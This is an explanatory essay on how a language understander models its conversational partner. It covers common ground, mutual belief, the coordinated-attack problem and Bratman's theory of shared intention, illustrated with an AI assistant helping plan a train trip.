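# How a language understander models its conversational partner: shared beliefs, shared intentions and dialogue AI

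## What a model of the conversational partner is

A partner model is one person's representation of what their conversational partner believes, wants and intends, and of how much of this the two share. Psychologists look for such models in people. Philosophers ask what it takes for two people to share a belief or an intention. Since at least the late 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to write programs that reason about what a user believes and is trying to do.

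People use a model of their conversational partner both when they listen and when they speak, and *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) brings together evidence of both. When listeners hear an adult talk about needing a teddy bear to fall asleep, their brains respond within a few hundred milliseconds, much as they do to a word that makes no sense in its sentence. Speakers describing postcards of New York used bare place names once they believed their partner was a New Yorker, and gave fuller descriptions when they did not.

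### Why a conversation needs one and a text often does not

Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, compares two scenes. In the first, Steff takes a language test that involves reading short paragraphs and answering questions about them. Researchers test computer programs in much the same way. For example, a paragraph mentions that the Coca-Cola Company bottles Barq's root beer, and the question is whether Barq's is a Pepsi product. A reader can answer "no" without knowing who wrote the paragraph or why. In the second scene, Steff leaves the exam room, sees a friend and says "next time", and the friend replies "drinks?" The words are simpler than anything in the test, yet a stranger could not tell what Steff hopes for next time or why the friend suggests drinks. The friend presumably knows about the exam, and knows that Steff is relying on that knowledge.

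*On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) explains the difference with two dimensions along which uses of language vary: how much the parties can respond to each other as they go, and how much background they share. An article for strangers is low on both. Its writer cannot see when a reader is puzzled and cannot assume much, so has to spell things out in advance. Friends talking face to face leave out whatever they expect the other to supply, and rely on an interruption if they have misjudged it. The two dimensions can vary independently (a letter to a sister has plenty of shared background and no chance to interrupt), so the contrast is one of degree. Schlangen claims only that it "might be possible" to understand a text without reference to its author.

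Speakers use different language when their listener can respond. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes a 1966 experiment in which Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had people describe the same odd drawings repeatedly. With a live partner who could say "uh-huh" or "which one?", the average description shrank from ten words to two, and "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "the martini". People who spoke into a tape recorder for a future listener did not shorten their descriptions.

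A listener also has to work out what background knowledge the speaker *takes* to be shared. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, imagine Anne mentioning to Pierre "the man you met yesterday". Pierre met many men yesterday, so his own knowledge of the day doesn't tell him which one she means. But he knows that Anne is aware of only one of those meetings, the one with Jacques, so he can conclude that she means Jacques.

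Clark and two colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on the Stanford campus with a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing next to David Stockman, his much less famous budget director. When the experimenter asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 per cent of people answered "Reagan" and nobody answered "Stockman". When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20 per cent answered "Stockman" and, by Clark and Bangerter's account, nobody answered "Reagan", though the earlier report by Clark and Murphy has two people out of 20 choosing Reagan. Everyone else asked which man he meant, so the second question mostly made people doubt that he meant Reagan without convincing them that he meant Stockman. The photograph and the words "this man" were the same both times, but the questions differed in what the experimenter seemed to think his listener knew.

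Madureira and Schlangen (2024) argue in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* that even an overhearer who hears every word can only guess what the speakers meant, because the speakers fit their words to each other. In a small pilot, they showed three people 90 moments from a game in which one player tells another how to rebuild a picture, and had them decide whether to ask for clarification. The three barely agreed (a mean kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the mean fell to 0.06 when they counted the original player's decision as a fourth opinion. Much of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between people, and three is a very small number, but these readers evidently could not tell from a transcript what the player had needed to know.

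### Schlangen's five models

In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen sketches an understander that draws on five models. The first is a language model, in a much narrower sense than the large language models behind today's chatbots. It maps between forms and meanings. For example, "bonnet" maps to an engine cover in British English and a hat in American English.

Most of the other examples come from a companion paper, Schlangen's *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (2023). The world model holds general knowledge. In "I couldn't put the coat into the suitcase because it was too small", "it" could grammatically refer to either the coat or the suitcase, but a listener who knows about packing understands that it means the suitcase. The situation model represents the situation being discussed and the one the speakers are in. If someone describes watching two people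 go into a room and adds, "but when I followed, the room was empty", the "but" makes sense to a listener who pictures the two people in the room and expects them to still be there. The discourse model keeps track of what the speakers have said and how it connects. If one person asks whether John is coming to the party and the other says "No, he's busy", the listener uses this model to work out that "he" is John and that "no" answers the question.

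That leaves the agent model, which represents the beliefs, desires and intentions of the participants, including the understander. For example, A offers B coffee, and B says "It's late." This is a refusal if B wants to sleep tonight, but it may well be an acceptance if B has to stay up and finish something. The understander cannot use the other four models to tell which one B means.

Schlangen expects the language and world models to change rarely and the other three to change continuously. He leaves open how to build them. A program might have five components, or it might be a single network in which nothing corresponds neatly to the five. The sketch is a conceptual analysis without experiments, though some of its parts have independent support. McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, describe a classic study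 in which people heard that two frogs rested beside a floating log and a fish swam under it. They later rejected a version in which the fish swam under "them". If the frogs had been *on* the log, people accepted "them", since a fish under the log would also be under the frogs. People remembered the scene but not the exact wording, as one would expect of someone with a situation model.

### The part that records what is shared

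The first four models may be enough for some texts, but conversation also involves the agent model. Within it, a segment for the partner records which parts of the other models the understander "deems to be shared", in Schlangen's phrase. The partner model is therefore partly a set of marks on the understander's other knowledge. A British driver who tells an American that the bonnet is dented has wrongly marked part of the language model as shared. The New York postcards example involves the world model. According to a study that Wu and Cai cite, speakers also mention fewer of the events that an addressee has already heard about. To do this, they need a record of the discourse with that particular person.

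Wu and Cai's own partner model has different contents, and the comparison is useful. It consists of three parameters: the partner's identity Π, the reliability Φ with which this partner's words match their meanings, and how knowledgeable the partner is, Λ. A listener who hears an utterance *u* chooses the message *m* that maximises

$$\log P(u \mid m; \Pi, \Phi) + \log P(m; \Pi, \Lambda).$$

The first term measures how well the message fits the words, and the second how likely this partner is to mean it. A foreign accent can lower the listener's estimate of Φ, so that the listener relies less on the words. That would explain why people who hear "the mother gave the candle the daughter" in such an accent more often think the daughter got the candle. These are fairly general traits of a person, but a conversational partner model also needs specific information, such as that this person has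 not yet heard about a particular cancelled train. Wu and Cai's equations exclude the decision to leave out what an addressee has already heard.

Schlangen's "deems" also makes the record only the understander's estimate, which can be wrong. The sentence gives two references but no argument about what would make the estimate right. One is Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which develops a theory of intentions as elements of a person's partial plans. It is about the intentions of individuals, and none of its ten chapters is devoted to shared intention. The other is an entire volume, *Intentions in Communication*, which Cohen, Morgan and Pollack (1990) edited from the papers of a 1987 workshop. Some of the papers bear on sharing. John Searle writes on collective intentions, Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner on plans for discourse, and Herbert Clark and Deanna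 Wilkes-Gibbs on referring as a collaborative process. Others, such as Bratman's "What is intention?", start from the single agent.

In the companion paper, Schlangen cites Bratman's book for the importance of modelling agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and the 1990 volume for the role of the agent model in interpreting discourse. That seems to describe better what the two references support. *On General Language Understanding* connects the shared part to common ground and to grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, gloss common ground as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions". *On General Language Understanding* then moves on to measurement and to understanding as a social commitment, without developing an account of when a belief or an intention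 counts as shared.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Suppose Ana is planning a trip to Leeds with the help of an AI assistant. A *belief* of hers represents things as being a certain way, and it needs correcting if the world turns out otherwise. If she has a *desire* to be in Leeds and is not there, the desire is not mistaken, but she has to get there to satisfy it. An *intention* also aims at changing the world, but it adds a commitment. Ana can keep wanting both a late start and an early arrival, but once she intends to take the 9:10, she has settled the matter, at least for now, and can set her alarm accordingly. Her plan is partial in Bratman's sense because she need not yet know how she will get to the station.

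Listeners infer all three from very little. In a 1991 review of *Intentions in Communication*, Ramsay imagines two badminton players in a hall that a boxing club uses after them. One asks "Do you know the time?" and the other replies that the boxing club have cancelled their booking. The second player has inferred that her partner wants to know the time, and therefore probably wants to play another game. She does not know the time, but she knows that the usual reason to stop has gone, so her reply is helpful even though it leaves the question unanswered.

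Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. If the assistant believes that Ana believes the train runs, it has a *nested belief*, which it can hold even if it believes the train does not run. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) annotates these layers of belief in a dialogue between a searcher and a director. One entry records the searcher's belief that there is a filing cabinet ahead, and another records what the searcher believes the director believes about it. A separate "Common Belief" entry contains, in one example, the pair's shared goal of getting green boxes.

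### The trip to Leeds

Ana's meeting in Leeds is at 14:00. She has told the assistant so, and it has confirmed the time. It has also looked up the trains and found that the 9:10 is cancelled, but has not told her yet. In this example, saying that the assistant "believes" something means only that it stores it and acts on it as true.

| Item | Status for the assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting in Leeds is at 14:00 | Shared | Ana said it and the assistant confirmed it |
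| The 9:10 is cancelled | Private | The assistant looked it up and has not told Ana |
| The 9:10 runs | Attributed to Ana | Her plan makes sense only if she believes it |
| Ana wants to arrive early to see a friend | Guessed | It would fit her choice of train, but she has not said so |

Now Ana says, "I'll take the 9:10, then." A good reply would be something like "The 9:10 is cancelled, I'm afraid. A later train still gets you there for the meeting, or would you rather be in Leeds earlier?" The reply presents the cancellation as news because Ana doesn't know about it, and mentions "the meeting" without repeating the time because she already knows when it is. The final question allows for the friend without mentioning them.

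Confusing the rows leads to different errors. If the assistant adopts Ana's belief, it says "Good choice" and she goes to the station for nothing. If it treats the cancellation as already shared, it has to interpret her message as a joke or a reference to another day, because people don't normally announce that they will take a train they know is cancelled. If it treats its guess as shared, it says "That leaves you time for your friend", which is unsettling if Ana never mentioned a friend and baffling if there is no friend. The mildest error is to treat the meeting time as if Ana did not have it. She then has to read it again and may wonder whether it has changed.

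The assistant is free to tell Ana about the train. In other settings, it must also record who may hear a private item. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 workplace scenarios of this kind for groups of three to five AI agents. In one, a human-resources agent has to coordinate layoffs with a manager and a finance agent without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. The best of the six models tested, OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5, scored 62 per cent on a combined measure of sharing information, asking for it, promptness and discretion. With the older GPT-4o, a prompting method based on tracking the other agents' beliefs cut the rate of serious leaks from 9.9 to 2.7 per cent.

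The assistant's reply to Ana also changes the table. Once she has read it and answered "oh, right", the cancellation is no longer private and she no longer believes the 9:10 runs. If she closed the app before the message arrived, neither change has happened, but the assistant's record of what it sent is the same either way.

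## When a belief counts as shared

Ana and the assistant share a belief about the time of her meeting because she said it and the assistant confirmed it. Each of them knowing the time separately would not have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) begins with two examples. In the first, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same news in a separate email. Both men believe she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. In the second, she sends one email to both men, so either can mention her visit to the other without explaining it.

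After the joint email, each man also believes that the other believes it, but this is still not enough for the belief to count as shared.

### The film at the Roxy

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, imagine a Marx Brothers festival at a cinema called the Roxy. Ann and Bob read in the early newspaper that tonight's film is *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Later Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?", meaning *Monkey Business*. Whether she can expect him to understand depends on who saw the correction, and on who saw whom seeing it:

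1. Only Ann sees the correction. She knows the right film, but Bob will think of *A Day at the Races*.
2. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later finds the circle, but Bob has no way of knowing that she did. Ann knows that Bob knows the right film. Bob supposes that she still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he will probably take her to mean that.
3. Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and then watches, unseen, as Bob finds her mark. Now she knows that Bob knows that she knows. But Bob supposes that she thinks *he* still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he may conclude that she is asking about that film.
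4. Bob circles the correction, Ann finds the circle, and Bob sees her find it. Ann sees him watching in a mirror, and he doesn't notice. She knows that Bob knows that she knows that he knows. Bob, however, does not know that she saw him, so the same doubt returns one level up.

The series can continue indefinitely, because another unseen observer can always make the next level fail. Clark and Marshall conclude that Ann needs what the philosopher Stephen Schiffer had called *mutual knowledge* in 1972: Ann knows that p, Bob knows that p, Ann knows that Bob knows that p, Bob knows that Ann knows that p, and so on without end. *Mutual belief* has the same structure with "believes" in place of "knows". It suits conversation better because two people can take it as shared that Napoleon was Greek, which they cannot know because it is false.

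The later cases are less convincing. If only Ann knows about the correction, Bob will almost certainly think of the wrong film. In the mirror case, he might well think of the film he knows is showing, but Ann has no guarantee that he will understand her. Clark and Marshall themselves joke that anything beyond four levels "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry".

Still, an extra level can make a practical difference. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Suppose there are two children, Alice and Bob, who are both muddy and can each see only the other's forehead. If their father just keeps asking whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, they keep saying no. If he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, they both say no the first time he asks and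 yes the second. Both already knew what he announced, but Alice did not know that *Bob* knew it, because her own forehead might have been clean. After the announcement, Bob would have said yes at once if he had seen that her forehead was clean, so Alice can infer from his first "no" that it is muddy.

### Three representations of common ground

Common ground is the sum of what people mutually know, believe, assume and perceive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives three ways to represent it, using the example of Ken and Maggy, who expect to meet at the British Museum at noon. In the definitions below, p is that expectation, and "has information" means knowing, believing, assuming or perceiving.

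The *iterated* form extends Schiffer's list to groups of any size. A proposition p is common ground for the members of a group if and only if:

1. each has information that p;
2. each has information that each has information that p;
3. each has information that each has information that each has information that p; and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses write this compactly for knowledge. If $Ep$ means "everyone in the group knows that p" and $E^2p$ means "everyone knows that everyone knows that p", then common knowledge, their term for mutual knowledge, is

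$$Cp \equiv Ep \wedge E^2p \wedge E^3p \wedge \cdots$$

The *shared-basis* form comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). It adds a basis b, such as the conversation in which Ken and Maggy agreed to meet. Then p is common ground if and only if:

1. each has information that b holds;
2. b indicates to each that each has information that b holds;
3. b indicates to each that p.

The *reflexive* form, which Gilbert Harman (1977) and Philip Cohen (1978) proposed, leaves out the basis. Here p is common ground if and only if (x) each member has information that p and that x. The definition refers to itself, much as "This sentence contains five words" does. In Halpern and Moses's corresponding equation, $Cp \equiv E(p \wedge Cp)$, something is common knowledge when everyone knows both it and that it is common knowledge.

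### Counting the nested beliefs

The first line of the iterated form stands for one proposition per person. In a group of n people, the second line stands for n² propositions, the third for n³, and so on. Over four levels that makes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} n^k = n + n^2 + n^3 + n^4.$$

For Ken and Maggy, the total is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30. Adding one friend raises the total to 120, and adding a second raises it to 340. For nine tourists and their guide, it is 11,110.

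Some of these propositions are redundant, such as "Ken believes that Ken believes that Maggy believes that p". Such repetitions add nothing on the usual assumption that people believe they believe something exactly when they do believe it. Without them, level k has n(n − 1)^(k−1) propositions. Over four levels, that makes only eight for Ken and Maggy, but 8,200 for the tour group. A pair might therefore manage four levels, though a case like the mirror could still make them wrong at the fifth.

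Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally check even a few levels. They cite a study in which no more than half of twelve-year-olds could describe cartoons of one person thinking about another's thoughts about the first. Yet children of six to eight mostly use phrases like "the dog" appropriately. The cartoon task required children to put the nesting into words, which may be harder than using it, and Clark and Marshall don't treat the comparison as decisive. Their main argument is that the same evidence can support every level. If Ann and Bob had looked at the correction together, that event would have been her best evidence for the third level and equally for all the others, so she would have no reason to check them separately.

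### From a basis to the endless list

The shared-basis form is finite because it has three clauses, however large the group is. Clark and Marshall use a candle to show how the list of nested beliefs follows from it. The basis is a scene in which Ann and Bob sit facing each other across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann assumes that Bob is rational and is attending to the candle at the same time as she is, so she concludes that he knows it is there. If he is reasoning in the same way, he has concluded that she knows it is there, so she can also conclude that he knows that she knows. She could continue this reasoning indefinitely.

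These assumptions of simultaneity, attention and rationality must also apply at higher levels. To reach the third level, Ann must suppose that Bob also takes *her* to be attentive and rational. If she thought he believed she was asleep with her eyes open, the chain would stop there.

Even when the assumptions hold, the basis provides only a series of *reasons* to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to arguments of this kind because someone can be entitled to the next belief without having it. Lewis had allowed for that. Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common ground* of *Using Language*, quotes Lewis's warning that the series is "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Ann does not need infinitely many thoughts about the candle, only a situation in which she could work out any level that came to matter. In each film case, some level is false,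 so she could not reach it in this way.

Clark regards the shared basis as more fundamental than the reflexive form, which can hold by accident. Suppose a father and son each believe it is common ground that the father will be home at six. The father believes this because of a note he left, which his son never read, and the son because of a different note, which his father never received. By Clark's account, they have the mutual belief, but neither is justified in it. If the father mentioned "my note", his son would not know what he was talking about.

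The example also fits a result in Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002). In his idealised logic, a proposition is common belief in a group exactly when every member *believes* that it is common belief. Two people may differ about what they share, but only if at least one of them has a false belief. Each person can contribute only their own belief about what is shared, so a partner model can record only what the understander deems to be shared.

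### Communal and personal common ground

The shared basis may be membership of the same community, which gives people *communal* common ground. For example, once two people mutually believe that they are both paediatricians, each can take much of medicine as shared without having discussed it. *Personal* common ground rests on events that particular people have experienced together, especially their conversations. Clark and Marshall compare communal common ground to an encyclopedia with chapters for different communities, and personal common ground to a diary.

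Two people who belong to the same community can treat its knowledge as shared only if both know that they have recognized each other as members. Ann may know that Bob is a fellow chess addict, but if he doesn't know that she knows, she can't yet treat the names of openings as shared with him. Clark adds that outsiders have only a rough idea of what insiders know. For example, someone who doesn't know New Zealand's geography can still assume that a New Zealander does.

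The weaker the evidence for personal common ground, the more people have to assume. Two people looking at the same candle need only the three assumptions above. If Ann instead tells Bob "I bought a candle yesterday", she must also assume that he understood her and believes the candle exists. If she then mentions "the wick", she relies on both of them knowing that candles have wicks, which combines personal and communal common ground.

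Clark and Marshall find some support for this ordering in how speakers repair a misunderstanding. When Ann says "The book over there is mine" and Bob asks which one, she can pick it up and say "This one". If she had held it up first, putting it back and describing it would be absurd. The examples are invented but easy to recognise.

### Accepting something without believing it

People sometimes talk on the basis of things they don't believe. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob at a party that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he also knows which man she means and the drink is irrelevant, so he doesn't correct her.

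Stalnaker says that Bob *accepts* that the man is drinking a martini, which means he treats it as true for some purpose, in this case the conversation. Belief is the simplest reason to accept something, but people also accept things for the sake of argument, or presume innocence to be fair. Stalnaker therefore defines p as common ground when all accept that p, all believe that all accept that p, all believe that all believe that all accept that p, and so on. This definition weakens only the innermost attitude, from belief to acceptance. Alice and Bob can pretend that the man is drinking a martini, but they need real beliefs about what they both accept, or they will misunderstand each other.

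The boundary between acceptance and belief can be hard to draw. Suppose a driver stopped for speeding asks a police officer whether they can "settle this right now". Both may realise that the driver is offering a bribe, but neither is willing to treat the offer as having been said. In later work, Stalnaker allows that the two can mutually believe this without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this contradicts his theory, in which mutual belief entails mutual acceptance. The example suggests that a partner model should also distinguish what both parties believe from what either may openly rely on.

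### Messages that may not arrive

The candle works as a basis because both people are in front of it at the same moment. People who communicate by message have no such moment. Halpern and Moses examine the consequences with the *coordinated attack* problem, in which two generals are on separate hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. The generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose alone, so neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may be captured on the way.

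General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so B sends an acknowledgement. It also arrives, but B does not know whether A received it, and B realises that A would not attack without it. A would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivered message adds only one level of knowledge.

No cleverer exchange of messages would help, as Halpern and Moses show by induction on the number of messages delivered:

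1. If no message arrives, there is no joint attack, because the generals started without a plan.
2. Suppose that k messages cannot be enough, but that k + 1 can. Whoever sends the last message then attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. The procedure guarantees that the generals attack together, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k messages were enough, which contradicts the supposition.

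So a procedure that prevents a general from attacking alone also prevents any attack, even on a night when every messenger gets through. This follows from two more general results. Whenever the generals attack under a correct procedure, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. And where messages can always fail, sending them creates no common knowledge that would not have arisen anyway. Generals who share a clock, for example, need no messages to gain common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five. Reliable delivery would not fully solve the problem, because common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same instant, and practical computer networks cannot ensure that.

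The generals' problem is unusually demanding because they need a guarantee and must act simultaneously. Halpern and Moses describe weaker states of knowledge that networks can achieve, which are enough when people need only act eventually, or within a set time of each other. They also consider when people can safely treat a fact as common knowledge even though it is not, which is roughly when nothing they will ever encounter conflicts with the assumption. Much of conversation seems closer to these weaker cases than to the generals' problem. If Ana turns out not to have read a message, the assistant can usually send another, and people routinely settle for understanding each other well enough for their purpose.

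### Lederman's sailboat

In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that even people looking at the same object fail to have common knowledge of it. In his example, Roman and Columba are perfect reasoners on a game show. The hosts show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with one with a 300 cm mast. If the new mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. If only one presses, that person pays $100. They can see the boat and each other's faces. The fact that the new mast is taller than 100 cm seems as public as any fact could be.

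Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. People's perception varies slightly, so for all he knows it looks 3 per cent shorter to Columba, at 291 cm. He also knows that if it did look 291 cm tall to her, then for all *she* knew it would look 3 per cent shorter again to him, at about 282 cm. The reasoning passes back and forth between them, and after 37 steps it reaches

$$0.97^{37} \times 300 \approx 97.2 \text{ cm}.$$

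Because things may be as they look, one more step takes the argument from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is. Roman and Columba therefore do not know, at the 38th level of "they both know that they both know", that the mast is taller than 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge of it. Lederman bases the 3 per cent figure loosely on experiments in which people compared sizes. A smaller figure would only require more steps.

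The same method works for colour and shape. Small distortions eventually lead to a possibility in which Roman looks like a rock to Columba. Because rocks know nothing, Lederman concludes that, on similar assumptions, the two have no common knowledge of anything. He does not claim to have proved this for everyone, since the argument requires the contestants to have public information about how much perception varies, and people rarely if ever have that. But he thinks the argument gives good reason to explore the hypothesis that people never have common knowledge.

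His objection is that people cannot see exactly how things look to someone else. He rejects the familiar objection that shared belief would require an infinite mind, because knowing infinitely many things can be easy. Anyone who knows that there are no unicorns also knows that there is not exactly one, not exactly two, and so on for every number.

Changing the representation does not avoid the argument. Lewis, Harman, and Clark and Marshall all hold that their definitions lead to the full iterated list under ideal conditions, and Lederman's contestants are as close to ideal as people with ordinary eyes can be. But he agrees that these definitions do not entail the list for ordinary people. Ken and Maggy could satisfy Lewis's three clauses even if the list fails for them somewhere above the thirtieth level.

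### Replies to the sceptical argument

A theory can avoid this problem by requiring only a few levels. Lederman accepts that, with his figures, a theory that requires fewer than 37 survives. The philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish stopped at three in 1979, saying that only "spies or deceptive intimates" were likely to differ at higher levels. The mirror case is then a genuine but rare exception, which seems acceptable for a theory of ordinary talk.

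One can also dispute the premise about perception. Lederman supports it by pointing out that people who judge a 3 per cent difference correctly only 80 per cent of the time do not *know* the answer, just as nobody knows that a coin biased 80 per cent towards heads will land heads. Someone who thinks that Roman can know, in normal conditions, that the mast looks much the same to Columba will not accept the first step.

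*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts that some of the sceptical arguments are sound for ordinary people, but keeps the theories that use common knowledge as descriptions of ideally rational people who are "qualitatively different from us", not as predictions of how we behave. This leaves the mathematics intact but doesn't explain what ordinary speakers have instead. In *Common knowledge and its limits*, Nagel (2024) replaces the iterated definition. On her account, a group has common knowledge when symmetrical signalling, such as eye contact, unites its members in a single state of mind whose content must be true. This fits the candle better than an email that Betty's friends open hours apart.

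Lederman answers that people can coordinate without common knowledge. Roman should press the button if he knows that Columba will press hers, and he can know that from experience. People do not usually walk into each other on the street or drop the soup while passing it to a neighbour. Whether acting *together* requires mutual belief is a separate question, and it matters for Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint commitment.

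### What the assistant would store

The assistant has marked the time of Ana's meeting as shared. What that mark amounts to depends on the representation:

| Representation | The assistant's record of the meeting time |
|---|---|
| Iterated | The meeting is at 14:00; Ana believes this; Ana believes that the assistant believes it; and so on, to whatever depth the designers choose |
| Reflexive | A single entry: Ana and the assistant both believe that the meeting is at 14:00, and both believe this entry |
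| Shared basis | The meeting is at 14:00, with a link to the messages in which Ana gave the time and the assistant confirmed it |

The three would produce much the same replies about a fact that nobody disputes, but they differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant tells Ana that the 9:10 is cancelled, she answers "oh, right", and the assistant marks the cancellation as shared. Ana's next message shows that she was answering an earlier remark about the platform and has not yet read about the cancellation.

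With an iterated record, the assistant must find and remove each nested belief it added because of the misreading. A reflexive entry is easy to delete, but nothing in it shows that it depended on Ana's reply. With a shared basis, the assistant can follow the link to "oh, right", see that those words are no longer evidence that Ana read the news, and mark the cancellation as private again. The meeting time stays shared because it has a different basis.

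## Bratman's account of shared intention

Two people can share every relevant belief and still not be acting together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers walk alongside each other on a crowded pavement without colliding. Each watches the other, adjusts and expects the other to adjust, and both can see that this is happening. They are coordinating, but they are not walking together as two friends would be. In an earlier draft, Bratman (2008) considers a model in which each person pursues what they value in light of what the other is doing, and all of this is common knowledge. The strangers could satisfy that model, so it does not capture what distinguishes them from the friends.

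People can make the same movements whether or not they are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing a piece in the same park could make exactly the same movements. Searle thinks the difference lies in what they intend. Most philosophers who write about acting together agree that it involves a *shared intention*, but they disagree about what that is. Bratman tries to build it from the ordinary intentions of individuals.

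### Plans in one person's life

Bratman begins with a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan leaves him with the problem of how to get there and rules out buying a ticket to Paris instead. Like Ana's plan to take the 9:10, it is partial, because people have limited time to think and limited knowledge of the future.

A partial plan puts its owner under three kinds of rational pressure:

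- *Means-end coherence*: he has to fill in the plan in time. If he never gets round to buying a ticket, his planning has gone wrong.
- *Consistency*: he has to be able to carry out all his plans together, as far as he can tell.
- *Stability*: he should not keep reopening the question unless he learns something new.

Goals don't have to be as consistent with one another as plans do. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, illustrates this with a distinction from Bratman's earlier work. An academic can apply for a fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that she cannot hold both, and let the institutions decide, but she cannot rationally *plan* on having both.

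### The 1993 conditions

According to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, a shared intention serves to coordinate people's actions, coordinate their planning, and give them a framework for bargaining. If two people share an intention to cook dinner, they prepare the ingredients in a sensible order, bring different things from the shops, and argue about what to cook while taking for granted that they are cooking together.

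Bratman looked for a combination of individual attitudes that would do these jobs. Let J stand for some joint activity, such as painting a house. In his 1993 version, Tom and Priya share an intention to J if:

1. Tom intends that they J, and Priya intends that they J.
2. Each intends that they J because of, and in accordance with, both of those intentions and sub-plans that mesh.
3. The first two conditions are common knowledge between them.

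Sub-plans mesh when they can all be carried out together. If Tom plans to paint the whole house green and Priya plans to paint the whole house purple, their sub-plans do not mesh, and they do not seem to share an intention to paint it. If both happened to choose green but neither would have compromised if they had disagreed, their plans would match, but they would still lack the cooperative attitude that acting together involves.

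Bratman therefore requires each person to *intend* that the sub-plans mesh, but he does not explicitly require that the sub-plans actually do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Tom and Priya can share the intention while still disagreeing about the colour, provided both intend to end up with plans they can carry out together.

### The five building blocks

In the 2022 lecture, Bratman describes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston together. He builds it from five elements:

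1. Each intends that they travel there together.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention. Bratman calls this *interlocking*.
3. Each intends that they do so by way of sub-plans that mesh, and by responding to each other in ways that keep the trip on course.
4. Each person's intention will persist, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does. This is *persistence interdependence*.
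5. All of this is largely out in the open, so that each has access to evidence of it.

"Together" does not imply cooperation here, because the account would be circular if it did. Two passengers on the same plane travel together in this sense even if they have never met. Even in this weak sense, the strangers on the pavement lack the first element, because neither intends that the two of them walk anywhere.

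Interlocking also excludes cases of mutual coercion. Suppose Tom and Priya each intend that they go to Boston together, and each plans to achieve this by throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Interlocking excludes this case because neither plans to get there by way of the other's intention.

*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig's commentary on Bratman's 2014 book, gives a gentler example. Four neighbours around a courtyard are each preparing to sing the national anthem at an audition. Each knows that the other three will practise it at six o'clock with their windows open, but does not know that the others know this too. Each decides to join in, intending that the four of them sing the anthem together. They produce a chorus but do not sing together intentionally, because none of them sees the others as sharing this intention.

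The example of the painters shows why it matters that the participants' plans fit together. Bratman added persistence interdependence in 1997, and it can have several sources. Two people planning a trip might find it no fun alone, need each other's help to board the plane, or have exchanged promises. Whatever the source, each can trust the other to some extent to continue as long as they themselves do.

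The openness requirement is weaker than the 1993 version's requirement of common knowledge. Two travellers can have good evidence of each other's intentions without holding an endless series of nested beliefs. The lecture's version therefore seems less vulnerable to Lederman's argument that people may never have common knowledge.

### From individual rationality to cooperation

Bratman argues that when these five elements are in place, the norms of individual planning are enough to make people cooperate. Suppose Priya cannot manage her luggage alone. Tom intends that *they* travel to Boston, so her getting on the plane is part of what he intends. Means-end coherence gives him a reason to carry a bag, just as a plan to go alone would give him a reason to buy a ticket. Consistency gives him a reason not to do anything that would keep her off the plane, such as taking the last seat.

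He also has reason to expect that Priya will keep her intention as long as he keeps his. Since he intends the trip to come about through her intention and through plans that mesh with hers, he has to work with her plans to get what he intends. The same reasoning applies to Priya, so they end up with consistent and complete plans, although each has followed only the norms that apply to a single planner.

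Much of this depends on what the intentions are about. If Tom intended only to get himself to Boston, Priya's luggage would put no such pressure on him. So the argument explains why people with these intentions cooperate, but not why they form them. The philosopher Abraham Roth agrees that partners' plans rationally constrain each other but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, does not accept that the constraint comes from each partner's intention to make the plans mesh.

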